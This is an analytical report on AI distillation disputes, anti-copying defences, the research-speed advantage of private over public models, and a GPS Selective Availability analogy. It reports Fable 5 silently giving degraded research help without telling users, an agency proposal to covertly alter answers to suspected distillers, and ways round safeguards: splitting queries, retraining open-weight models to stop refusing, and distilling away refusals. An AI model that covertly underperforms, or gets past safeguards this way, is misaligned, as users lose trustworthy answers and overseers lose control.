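Anthropic says it identified the February culprits with high confidence from network addresses, account details and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. But the American think tank SCSP points out in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody outside the industry has checked the counts. Anthropic also has a stake in the matter because it supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for them.

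The US government went further than the companies. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation the core of the accused companies' strategy and says that the Chinese government probably knew. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain the discrepancy, but the original R1 cannot have learned from GPT-5.

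China rejected the American claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to contain its AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Zhipu did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's October allegations, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. A Fudan University commentary (2026) describes a White House memo on distillation as an effort to keep access to AI and the rules of competition aligned with American interests.

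American companies also face accusations from authors and publishers of training on material without permission, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that one American company, Thinking Machines, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data.

### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The main disagreement is over where a modern model's ability comes from. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data, meaning another model's answers, mostly gets a model started, and that the large gains come later from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks that a program can check, and training strengthens whatever worked. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so those answers are of little use at this stage. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that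 it could skip the starting data, although the result was less efficient and less polished.

The essay also argues that Chinese companies could replace the data by paying experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, as Western developers do, but that querying a model is cheaper. The author's own company distills from other models, so he has experience of the practice and a reason to defend it.

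Lambert reached a similar view about the February accusations. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter much. He put Moonshot's and MiniMax's combined total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion tokens of such data in the Olmo 3 project, on which he worked. He thought that was enough to improve a model meaningfully but still doubted that distillation was crucial. DeepSeek's alleged total for two weeks of July was about 80 times its February figure, which weakens his point about DeepSeek's low volume.

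Lambert's later essay *How distillation is used today* argues that imitation matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. He thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have helped train Kimi K3, but the American agencies state that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train K3. The two claims cannot both be right, and neither side has published the training data that would settle the question.

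Benchmarks do not settle the dispute either. By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch's index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November. In a later comparison, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 5 points. The gap was no smaller after the large campaigns that Anthropic alleges took place in mid-2026 than in January 2025. But American models were improving throughout, and without distillation the gap might have grown.

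A better test would be to cut off the supply of answers and see whether Chinese models fall behind. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would be worst for independent developers, because larger technology companies have plenty of their own data. If the agencies are right, the damage should be severe and lasting.

### Countermeasures and their costs

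Anthropic may have started that experiment. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, estimates that new defences have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%. Models that finished training before then would not show the effect, so the short lags that observers measured in early December are weak evidence about it.

The defences work in three ways:

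- **Hidden reasoning.** Anthropic keeps Claude's reasoning from moving between accounts and conversations, and blocks requests that seem designed to extract it.
- **Usage limits.** It caps or bans persistent abusers, and charges for some requests that it blocks.
- **Detection.** It looks for the same kinds of prompts arriving in huge numbers from coordinated accounts. One such prompt looks harmless on its own.

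Measures against copying also burden honest users. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that they too can pay for blocked requests that produce no answer, and that several developers had to rewrite software that uses Claude. Anthropic puts its false alarm rate below 0.1%. If that is the share of honest requests it blocks, fewer than 1,000 in every million would fail. Hiding a model's reasoning also makes its answers harder for users to check.

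The American agencies recommend subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers. This would be worse than a refusal for an honest customer under suspicion, who would notice a refusal but might rely on a degraded answer.

The 90% to 99% figure comes from Anthropic's own evaluation, and the company does not know how long the defences will last. Tom's Hardware also notes that foreign developers have bought conversation logs from legitimate users, which limits on suspicious accounts would not prevent.

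### If everyone may ask, everyone may copy

These defences would suit a public advisor poorly. A company can ban a customer who lies about who it is, but anyone may consult a public advisor on equal terms, so a rival developer has no need to lie. The operator could limit how many questions each person asks, but the limit would have to be very low. At 100 questions a day each, 1,000 people would need only eight days to collect as many worked solutions as DeepSeek used to train smaller models on R1's answers. At one question a day they would need 800 days, but a limit that strict would make the advisor of little use to the public.

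Hiding the reasoning is more practical, but people who ask for medical or legal advice have good reason to want an explanation. Any explanation good enough to teach a person could also help train a model.

Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It says that Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from American models for GLM-5.3, which an American standards centre rated the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to The Tribune. Even if a public model refuses to help anyone break into a network, a model trained on its answers could gain much of the programming skill involved and might not refuse.

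So a public advisor's abilities would largely pass to any rival with enough computing power to train a good student model. Rivals who start far behind would gain most, which would narrow the range of capabilities. In Armstrong's formula, a narrower range makes the race more dangerous unless enmity falls by a larger proportion.

### Can the student pass its teacher?

Imitation alone should not take a student past its teacher, because the second term of the loss formula penalises the student for differing from the teacher even when the student's answer is better. If a third student gives Canberra 99%, Sydney 0.9% and Melbourne 0.1%, its answer is better than the teacher's, yet the second term adds a penalty of 0.14. A student trained only on that term would do best by copying the teacher's uncertainty and mistakes along with its knowledge. In Epoch's comparison, none of R1's four students beat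 it on any of the three tests.

There are exceptions, but most of them bring in information that the teacher did not supply:

1. **Correct answers.** The first term of the loss rewards the student for being right even when the teacher is unsure. Hinton and his co-authors found that a small weight on this term helped. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) notes that a student as large as its teacher can match or even beat it.
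2. **Filtering.** If a teacher solves 60% of problems and its attempts are independent, four attempts at each problem will include a correct one 97% of the time. A developer that can check the answers can train on the correct ones only, so its data is better than the teacher's average answer. In practice, a teacher tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, so the gain is smaller.
3. **Several teachers.** Suppose one teacher scores 100 in law and 80 in coding, and another scores the reverse. A student that reaches 95 in both has a higher average than either. If everyone used the same public advisor, rivals would have less opportunity to do this.

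Lambert gives a commercial example of a model passing its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was at one time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus, though he isn't certain which version. Anthropic also had full access to Opus and could train Sonnet in other ways. Lambert considers it unlikely, but not impossible, that Chinese models will pass American ones like this.

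A rival can also continue with reinforcement learning once it has copied what it can. Epoch sees distillation as a way to catch up, which then makes it easier to overtake the leader with a new idea. But Epoch's example training run takes three months, and a frontier that gains 15 points a year advances almost 4 points in that time. A developer that wants to lead has to make up that distance through its own research, which requires computing power that a public model's answers do not provide.

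## Can those behind catch up by asking a public model for research advice?

A developer that has learned what it can by copying a public model's answers could also ask the model for research advice. A model that answers any question would answer questions about how to fix a failing training run or which of ten new training methods to test first. A public model might therefore help its users build a better model.

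### What advice supplies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's researchers use AI, gives some idea of which research tasks AI advice can replace. Staff report that coding agents, which write and run code, are especially good at fixing problems with the systems used for experiments. Several teams that held office hours for these problems saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. A small company without such a team would gain even more from this help. OpenAI's researchers also use agents to write code and monitor experiments, but rarely for high-level planning.

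An Oracle AI would supply somewhat less, because it could suggest a fix but people would have to make it. Neither kind of system supplies chips. Much of AI research consists of training and testing models, and good advice about which experiment to run does little for a company that cannot afford to run it. The company also has to collect or buy most of its data, although it can train on the advisor's answers.

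Advice itself can be expensive. By August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. At those prices, a company with 100 researchers working 250 days a year would spend $15 million a year for median use and $175 million for heavy use. A free advisor would save it this money, but researchers could not use the advisor nearly this much if the operator limited everyone's questions to prevent copying.

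### The follower's speed

The following model is a simple illustration and does not come from the literature. A leader does research with the help of its own private model. A follower has equally good staff and as many chips, but it uses the public baseline, which is the model that the leader had L months ago. Capability doubles every d months, and research speed is proportional to the capability of the model that helps. Then:

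follower's speed ÷ leader's speed = 2^(−L/d)

If capability doubles every 12 months, a four-month lag puts the baseline a third of a doubling behind, and the follower works at 79% of the leader's speed. If capability doubles every two months, the same lag is two doublings, and the follower works at 25%.

| Doubling time (d) | 2-month lag | 4-month lag | 9-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 89% | 79% | 59% |
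| 6 months | 79% | 63% | 35% |
| 4 months | 71% | 50% | 21% |
| 2 months | 50% | 25% | 4% |

So the same lag sets the follower back more as AI research speeds up. In this model, the follower also never gets ahead of the baseline. Suppose d and L are both four months, the leader's model is at 100, and both the baseline and the follower's own model are at 50. Over the next four months, the leader's model gains 100 points and reaches 200. The follower works at half the speed, so its model gains 50 points and reaches 100. The baseline also reaches 100, because the leader was there four months earlier.

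The follower has spent four months building something that everyone can now use. This happens whatever L and d are, as long as the follower starts level with the baseline. The follower stays L months behind the leader, while the private margin in this example doubles from 50 to 100. The work might still be worthwhile as insurance against the provider withdrawing the public model. To do better than the baseline, the follower would need something else, such as more chips than the leader or an idea the leader has missed.

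The formula would be wrong in several cases. If chips limit research, a better advisor speeds it up less than the formula implies. If the provider refuses research questions, the lag is longer for research than for other uses. The follower might also learn from research the leader publishes, and so trail by less than L months. A model that scores twice as high on some scale may not make research twice as fast.

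### How much AI speeds up research now

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The estimate uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means AL4, where the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and a person supervises. The share was below 1% in February. No part of the work was at AL5.

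This is a very fast rise, but the figure measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and save little time if people already did those tasks quickly. Anthropic also based the estimate on internal records, such as Slack messages, which outsiders cannot check.

OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of its human researchers. However, in the six months to July, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per researcher who ran any reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown,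 so agents may not account for the whole increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

Anthropic's own measure of speed is more modest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's tests and risks, states that internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its development. It adds that the model is far from replacing Anthropic's research staff and that external tests supported this. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, ran one of these tests, using five tasks and ten working days of access to the model. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

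A doubling is a high bar, and AI could speed up research considerably without reaching it. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR who gives his own view and notes that some colleagues disagree, tried to estimate the speed-up from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce:

1. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2021–2024.
2. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. A standard economic formula then puts their total output at 8^0.5, or 2.83 times the old level.
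3. Research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a rough rule from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, 2.83 times the labour gives 1.77 times the speed.

So an eightfold rise in code is compatible with Anthropic's finding that the pace has not doubled. The estimated speedup could be too high, because AI often uses more lines of code than a person would to do the same thing. If it uses 1.83 times as many, Kwa's more detailed model puts researchers' output at 1.84 to 2.08 times the old level, and his rule then gives 1.4 to 1.5 times the speed. The estimate could also be too low, since AI probably helps with work other than coding.

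Asking researchers how much AI helps them is no more reliable. Kwa recalls a 2025 METR experiment in which software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raises the same problem with the staff surveys in an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. Its reviewers add that research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it.

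### Engineering without judgement

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents can do a whole research project. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 in model credit, chips for experiments and internet access. The papers' authors then graded what the agents wrote.

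The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half their credit. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems the authors later found, and the agents added caveats to the papers in response.

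A second test on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results. The sample was only two papers. The authors also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Models stronger than Opus 4.8 were available by the time the results came out, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test them.

A follower using a public model would not leave it alone for six days, because its own researchers would decide what to try and when to give up. The experiment therefore suggests that a public model helps most where a company has good researchers but too few engineers. At present the leader's staff also have to make most of these research decisions themselves, so a better model gives the leader little advantage in that part of the work.

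The evidence is limited to two papers and a few company reports. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data consist mainly of benchmarks, which may not reflect how much companies actually automate. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that nearly all the useful information comes from patchy, voluntary disclosures by the companies. It also warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

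### Chips and other bottlenecks

Greenblatt's rule makes it possible to add chips to the model. If the follower has a fraction k of the leader's computing power, and researchers' output doubles every d months because of better AI, then:

follower's speed ÷ leader's speed = 2^(−0.55L/d) × k^0.45

With a four-month lag, the results are:

| Doubling time of researchers' output | Same computing power | Half the leader's | A tenth of the leader's |
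|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 88% | 64% | 31% |
| 4 months | 68% | 50% | 24% |
| 2 months | 47% | 34% | 17% |

Kwa's figures give a rough value for d. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 and 8 times in the second quarter of 2026. By his formula, researchers' output rose from 1.58 to 2.83 times the old level in about six months, a rate of one doubling every seven months. A follower with a four-month lag would work at about 81% of the leader's speed with the same chips, and at about 29% with a tenth of them.

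By the same calculation, having a tenth of the chips slows a follower as much as using an advisor that is 19 months out of date. A public advisor would therefore help a large rival far more than a small one, even if it gave both the same answers. But the exponents are only a guess, and the growth in code per person slowed between the first and second quarters of 2026.

Human work can also be a bottleneck. The Decoder reports that human code review now limits Anthropic's pace, and it cites Amdahl's law, under which speeding up part of a job helps less and less as the rest takes up more of the time. Suppose review took 10% of the time before AI, and the leader's model does everything else 20 times as fast as people did, while the follower's does it 5 times as fast. The leader's research is then 6.9 times as fast as before and the follower's is 3.6 times as fast. The follower works at 52% of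 the leader's speed, although its model does the other work only a quarter as fast.

Kwa's analysis gives a reason to think that such bottlenecks are not absolute. If coding and the rest of research had to increase in proportion, and coding took half of researchers' time, no coding tool could have more than doubled their output of useful code. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code. Researchers may have found more uses for the extra code than a strict bottleneck would allow, or much of it may hardly matter, which Kwa also considers possible.

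Those who expect the gap to widen can argue that AI will remove the human bottlenecks too. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the leader's model could choose good research questions and the baseline could not, the leader would have a new kind of worker for L months, and a smooth doubling formula would understate its advantage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* places AI that builds and trains its own successors in the future, without giving a date.

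But even a fully automated researcher would need chips for its experiments. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear. According to Kwa, computing power is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's rule would speed up research by about 1.6 times a year even without a better advisor. A follower that cannot match this growth falls further behind even if the public model is as good as the leader's.

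### When the provider refuses to help

So far the baseline has been as useful for AI research as the leader's old model was. A provider can prevent this by limiting what the public model helps with. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with building the most advanced language models, according to a system card passage quoted by Willison (2026). The limits covered work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train very large models. Anthropic's reason was that recent models could speed up their own development. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but it thought that a ban alone would favour those most willing to break it.

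At first, Fable 5 gave worse help without the user being told. After researchers complained, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, but it kept them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that people who ask for help training frontier models now get answers from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. For those questions, followers lag by the age of Opus 4.8, however new Fable 5 is.

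Such limits are hard to draw. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that the border between developing frontier models and other AI research, including much safety research, is extremely blurry. A strict filter would block safety research, but a rival could get past a loose one by splitting its project into harmless-looking questions.

Anthropic's later releases suggest that the lag can be short without such limits. In July, Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5, which is generally available, as comparable in AI research to Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model released in June only to approved users. On that measure, customers were only a month or two behind. But Anthropic's own staff may have had Mythos 5 for some time before June, and customers can use the ability Anthropic measured only if Anthropic lets them.

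Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, proposed the opposite policy (Fortune, 2026). The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could use it for that purpose. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. In the simple model, this policy would swap the research speeds of the leader and the follower. If the leader had to use its model from four months ago, and capability doubled every four months, the follower would do research twice as fast as the leader.

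The frontier could still advance. The leader's researchers could continue with older models, and a follower that overtook the leader would set a new frontier. The rule would then apply to that company, and its rivals could use its model to overtake it. Howard's rule would keep any one company from staying ahead for long, but it would also speed up every company behind the leader.

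## What happened when the United States reserved GPS precision for its military?

For most of the 1990s, the United States offered the Global Positioning System (GPS) free to the world but deliberately made it less accurate than the version it kept for its own armed forces. GPS is a set of satellites whose signals let a receiver work out where it is. The deliberate error, called Selective Availability, gave the military more precise positioning than the public baseline. Limits on what a public AI model will help with have a similar purpose, but they are too recent to show how such an arrangement ends.

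### How the error worked

Each GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite, and it needs the distances to four satellites to calculate its position. If a satellite's clock is wrong by 80 billionths of a second, the distance is wrong by 24 metres, because light travels that far in that time.

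According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the military deliberately added errors to GPS signals. It varied the satellites' clocks and could also broadcast slightly false orbits. Only military receivers had the secret keys needed to remove both errors.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, listed the typical errors in one distance measurement. The deliberate error was 24 metres. The ionosphere, a layer of charged particles in the upper atmosphere, added 7 metres, and ordinary faults in the satellites' clocks and orbits added 3.6. Three other sources added 0.7 to 1.5 metres each. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total is the square root of the sum of their squares:

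√(24² + 7² + 3.6² + 1.5² + 1.2² + 0.7²) = 25.3 metres

The angles between the satellites typically double this error. Doubling it again gives 101 metres, the radius that contains about 95% of the positions a receiver reports. Without the deliberate error, the same calculation gives 32.5 metres.

The designers of GPS had not expected to need Selective Availability, which deliberately degraded the civilian signal. They thought the military signal would be accurate to 10 metres and the civilian one to 100, but tests of the first satellites showed a smaller gap. In the late 1970s, a report by the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting civilian accuracy to 300 to 500 metres. The Pentagon set the limit at 500 metres, changed it to 100 in 1983, and switched Selective Availability on in March 1990. By then, according to Penn State course notes, civilian receivers were accurate to much better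 than 100 metres. The military therefore got its advantage by lowering the public baseline, without making its own signal more accurate.

### Troops with civilian receivers

The military itself soon needed the public baseline, because it had too few receivers that could use the keys when it prepared for the Gulf War in 1990. It bought more than 10,000 civilian receivers, according to the National Research Council, and many units and soldiers ordered their own from manufacturers. Tank crews and infantry relied on GPS to avoid getting lost in the desert.

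The US government set the deliberate error in the civilian GPS signal to zero in September 1990 and restored it on 1 July 1991, according to its *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*. During those months, an Iraqi soldier with a civilian receiver would have had the same accuracy as an American with one. The military's accuracy advantage was useful only if it could equip its own forces to use it.

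### Removing the error without the key

Civilians also found a way to remove the error. Suppose a harbour sets up a receiver at a point whose position surveyors have measured exactly. The harbour can calculate how far away each satellite should be and compare this with the distance the receiver measures. For one satellite, with invented numbers and ignoring errors in the receivers' own clocks:

| | True distance | Measured distance | Error |
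|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour station | 20,200,000 m | 20,200,031 m | 31 m |
| Boat 40 km away | 20,210,000 m | 20,210,032 m | 32 m |

The station broadcasts a correction of −31 metres for that satellite by radio. The boat applies it, which leaves an error of 1 metre. The station does the same for every satellite in view. Perhaps 24 of the 31 metres are deliberate and 7 come from the atmosphere, but the station doesn't have to separate the two, because both receivers have nearly the same total error. This method is called differential GPS.

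The corrections go out of date as the satellite's clock error changes. The National Research Council estimated that a correction t seconds old is wrong by ½ × 0.004 × t² metres, which is 0.2 metres after 10 seconds and 7.2 metres after a minute. Without Selective Availability, a correction would stay accurate to 0.2 metres for about 22 minutes. Corrections also become less accurate further from the station, because false orbit data causes different errors in different places.

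Even so, differential GPS was more accurate than the service the military had reserved for itself. The National Research Council gives these figures:

| Service | Radius containing about 95% of positions |
|---|---|
| Civilian, with Selective Availability | 100 m |
| Civilian, without Selective Availability | About 30 m |
| Military | 21 m |
| Civilian, with differential corrections | Close to 1 m |

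By 1995, companies and governments were broadcasting corrections for the error that the US military added to civilian GPS signals, and these broadcasts covered most of the world's populated areas. The Federal Aviation Administration, the Coast Guard and the Army Corps of Engineers planned to cover the whole United States, so the government was paying both to create the error and to remove it. The error mostly affected people without the equipment to receive corrections. That equipment added several hundred dollars to the price of a receiver, and private correction services also charged a fee.

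### Whether to keep it

The Pentagon argued that an enemy was more likely to use the plain civilian signal, because differential GPS took more skill and effort. If an enemy did set up correction stations, American forces could find and destroy them or jam their broadcasts.

The National Research Council disagreed. A correction station was small, took less than an hour to install, and could broadcast in short, low-power bursts that were hard to detect. An enemy able to operate GPS-guided weapons could set one up too. The Council called continued reliance on Selective Availability "a strategy that will ultimately fail". It recommended setting the error to zero at once and abandoning the feature after three years. In a war, it said, American forces should jam the civilian frequency and navigate by an encrypted signal on another one. Jamming would deny an enemy the satellite signals altogether,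 so corrections would not help.

*The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a study for the White House by the research organisation RAND, also examined which targets the error protected. It estimated the damage that GPS-guided cruise missiles could do with 125 kilograms of explosive. Selective Availability could help to protect small, hardened targets, but it did little for larger ones such as ports and airfields. A missile with a nuclear, chemical or biological warhead could land hundreds of metres away and still be effective, and a missile that used differential corrections would be accurate despite the error.

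They still advised the government not to switch the feature off until it had consulted other countries and shown that it could block GPS and the correction signals where necessary. An offer to switch it off might also help the United States reach agreements with Europe and Japan. The two studies also disagreed about the benefits of switching it off. The National Research Council expected the receiver market to grow substantially, whereas Pace and colleagues thought falling prices mattered more to buyers than accuracy.

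Congress wanted a replacement too. It barred the Pentagon from using Selective Availability after 1 May 1996 unless the Pentagon submitted a plan that included ways to deny GPS to hostile forces, according to the text in UNOLS's *Defense Authorization Conference Report*. The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) summarises a directive that President Clinton approved in March 1996. Under the directive, the government intended to end Selective Availability within a decade, the policy would be reviewed every year from 2000, and the Pentagon had to develop measures against hostile use.

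### The switch-off

The United States ended Selective Availability after its first review. Memos released by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026) show that Defense Secretary William Cohen found it had "minimal military utility" and that the economic and international benefits of better civilian GPS far outweighed that utility. Hostile weapons that used GPS for targeting had not appeared as expected, and American forces had shown they could block the signals in one region.

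On 1 May, Clinton (2000) announced in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* that the United States would stop degrading civilian GPS signals at midnight and that civilian positions would be up to ten times more accurate. Receivers from Alaska to Antarctica recorded the change over a minute or two, shortly after midnight in Washington.

*Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, from the US National Geodetic Survey, plots a day of positions from a receiver in Erlanger, Kentucky, before Selective Availability was switched off and a day after. On 1 May, 95% of the positions fell within a radius of 45.0 metres, compared with 6.3 metres on 3 May. The area of uncertainty shrank from about 6,400 square metres to 125.

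Most civilians got slightly less accuracy than this, because the Erlanger receiver used two frequencies to cancel the error from the ionosphere, which an ordinary civilian receiver could not do. The government's *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) told users to expect 10 to 20 metres or better. The error before the switch-off was also well within the official limit of 100 metres, so accuracy at Erlanger improved by less than that figure suggests.

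Clinton's order left the feature on the satellites and told the Pentagon not to do anything that would prevent its return. Industry groups objected, according to Aviation Today, because makers of navigation equipment would still have to include software to correct an error that no satellite was broadcasting. On 18 September 2007, the government announced that it would buy the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Selective Availability Feature Eliminated from GPS III Satellites*.

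### What the military kept

The military kept its encrypted signal. Encryption protects its receivers against spoofing, in which an enemy broadcasts false signals to mislead them. *GPS Accuracy*, an official page, predicts that military and civilian GPS will eventually be equally accurate, but says military GPS will remain more secure and harder to jam.

So the military's advantage moved from precision to reliability under attack, which matters far more to a pilot over hostile territory than to a hiker. Jamming also affects fewer bystanders than Selective Availability did, because it disrupts GPS only in the area of the jammer instead of making civilian GPS worse everywhere at once. The government could therefore give everyone more precision and still deny GPS to an enemy on the battlefield.

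### Why others built their own systems

The United States hoped that a better free service would discourage rivals. Pace and colleagues had argued that a serious competitor was unlikely as long as the United States kept GPS free and reliable, because it is hard to compete with a free service. The National Research Council thought that ending Selective Availability might forestall rival systems. Europe was then considering whether to build its own system, Galileo, and the memo recommending that Clinton end Selective Availability stated, "We hope to discourage Galileo's development."

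On 2 May 2000, the head of NASA told a satellite navigation conference in Edinburgh that the United States had stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal. *Deselecting Unavailability*, a journalist's recollection of the conference in Inside GNSS, describes the timing as no coincidence. Europe went ahead with Galileo anyway, and Russia rebuilt its own system, GLONASS, which had never degraded its civilian signal. China launched its first BeiDou satellite later in 2000 and completed a global system in 2020.

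The deliberate error made other governments uneasy. A joint report by the National Research Council and the National Academy of Public Administration, quoted by the aviation journalist Lopez, found that it "sustains foreign doubts" about America's commitment to GPS as a global service. But the European Union approved the money to develop Galileo in March 2002, almost two years after the United States removed the error. The American military still controlled GPS and could deny it to others. European governments wanted a system under civilian control, as well as jobs and a share of a growing market. Fear of losing access to GPS was one motive among several, and nobody can say whether Galileo would have gone ahead without it.

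China started work on BeiDou in 1994, so a missile incident in 1996 cannot have been the reason for starting it, though it may have increased support for the programme. The incident features in a popular story that China built BeiDou mainly because it feared being denied GPS. A retired Chinese colonel told the South China Morning Post in 2009 that China had lost track of missiles it fired near Taiwan, and that it suspected the United States had interfered with GPS. The United States has not confirmed this. Selective Availability was an unlikely cause because it could not target one region, so a sudden increase in the error would have affected receivers all over the world.

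Like GPS, Galileo and BeiDou offer a free signal to everyone and reserve an encrypted one for approved users. Europe and China built them mainly to have systems that no other government could switch off, and secondarily to get more precision than GPS offered. Competition has still improved the public baseline. Since 2023, Galileo has broadcast free corrections that let suitable receivers find their position to within about 20 centimetres, compared with the 21 metres that the Pentagon once reserved for itself.

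### Satellite images and encryption

The United States has limited other technologies in similar ways. Until 2014, American companies could not sell most customers satellite images that showed detail finer than 50 centimetres. The GeoEye-1 satellite, launched in 2008, could capture detail as fine as 41 centimetres, so its owner had to blur the pictures before selling them. As foreign companies began to sell images almost as sharp, the government lowered the limit to 25 centimetres.

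Export controls on encryption reserved the stronger product for Americans. In the mid-1990s, the export version of the Netscape web browser encrypted messages with 40 secret bits, and the domestic version used 128. Forty bits allow about a trillion possible keys. In 1995, a French student found the right one in eight days by trying them on computers at the institutions where he worked and studied. Programmers abroad could also write strong encryption, because the methods were public. The government lifted most of the limits in January 2000, four months before it ended Selective Availability.

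In all three cases, the government relaxed its limits once outsiders could get something similar elsewhere. It kept the advantages that outsiders could not easily reproduce, including its own spy satellites, which take sharper pictures than any sold commercially.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI company that gives the public a restricted model and approved users a fuller one is withholding an ability the system already has, as the Pentagon did with GPS. GPS users could recover the lost precision with a receiver at a known point, much as people can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing requests. In both cases, people with few skills or little money are the most likely to be left with the restricted version.

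For most of the 1990s, one government provided nearly all satellite navigation, so it could raise the public baseline overnight with a single order. In AI, by contrast, several companies supply the public baseline, and a company that restricts its own model may lose customers to another. But AI companies can restrict access more precisely. A GPS receiver sends nothing back to the satellites, so their operator does not know who is using the signal, while a company that runs a chatbot sees every question and can refuse a single customer.

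A private version of GPS can also be only so much better than the public one, because error cannot fall below zero. If a civilian receiver is accurate to 6.3 metres, a private one can be at most 6.3 metres more accurate, which helps very little in finding a house or an ambulance. Nobody knows of a comparable limit for AI, so a private model could keep moving further ahead of a public one even as both improved.

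The most important difference between GPS and AI for racing is that a GPS signal, however accurate, does not help anyone build a better navigation system. Europe still had to design and launch its own satellites, and Galileo did not begin service until December 2016, more than 14 years after the European Union approved the money to develop it. A rival AI developer can train on a public model's answers and use its advice in research, so a company that improves its public model also helps its competitors build theirs.

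## Who gets the strongest AI models today, and for how long?

A stronger public AI model can help criminals as well as rival developers. In 2026 the leading companies withheld some abilities from the public in three ways: they released one model with different safeguards for different users, trained specialist models for vetted customers, and kept some models for their own staff.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5, which refuses less, was for approved users. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, from 5 November, is a specialist model that finds and exploits software flaws. OpenAI also used an unreleased model to write 722 mathematics manuscripts, which it published in October.

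### One model at several strengths

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for security professionals. When an ordinary customer asks GPT-5.6 Sol for help with an attack, software outside the model screens the request and may block it, and OpenAI has trained the model itself to refuse some requests. Members of the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, get the model without the screening, but it still refuses some requests that could serve attack or defence, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* explains. Members of the upper tier, Daybreak Red, get separate models that OpenAI has trained to be better at security work and to refuse less. Applicants to either tier must prove their identity and make legal declarations about how they will use the models.

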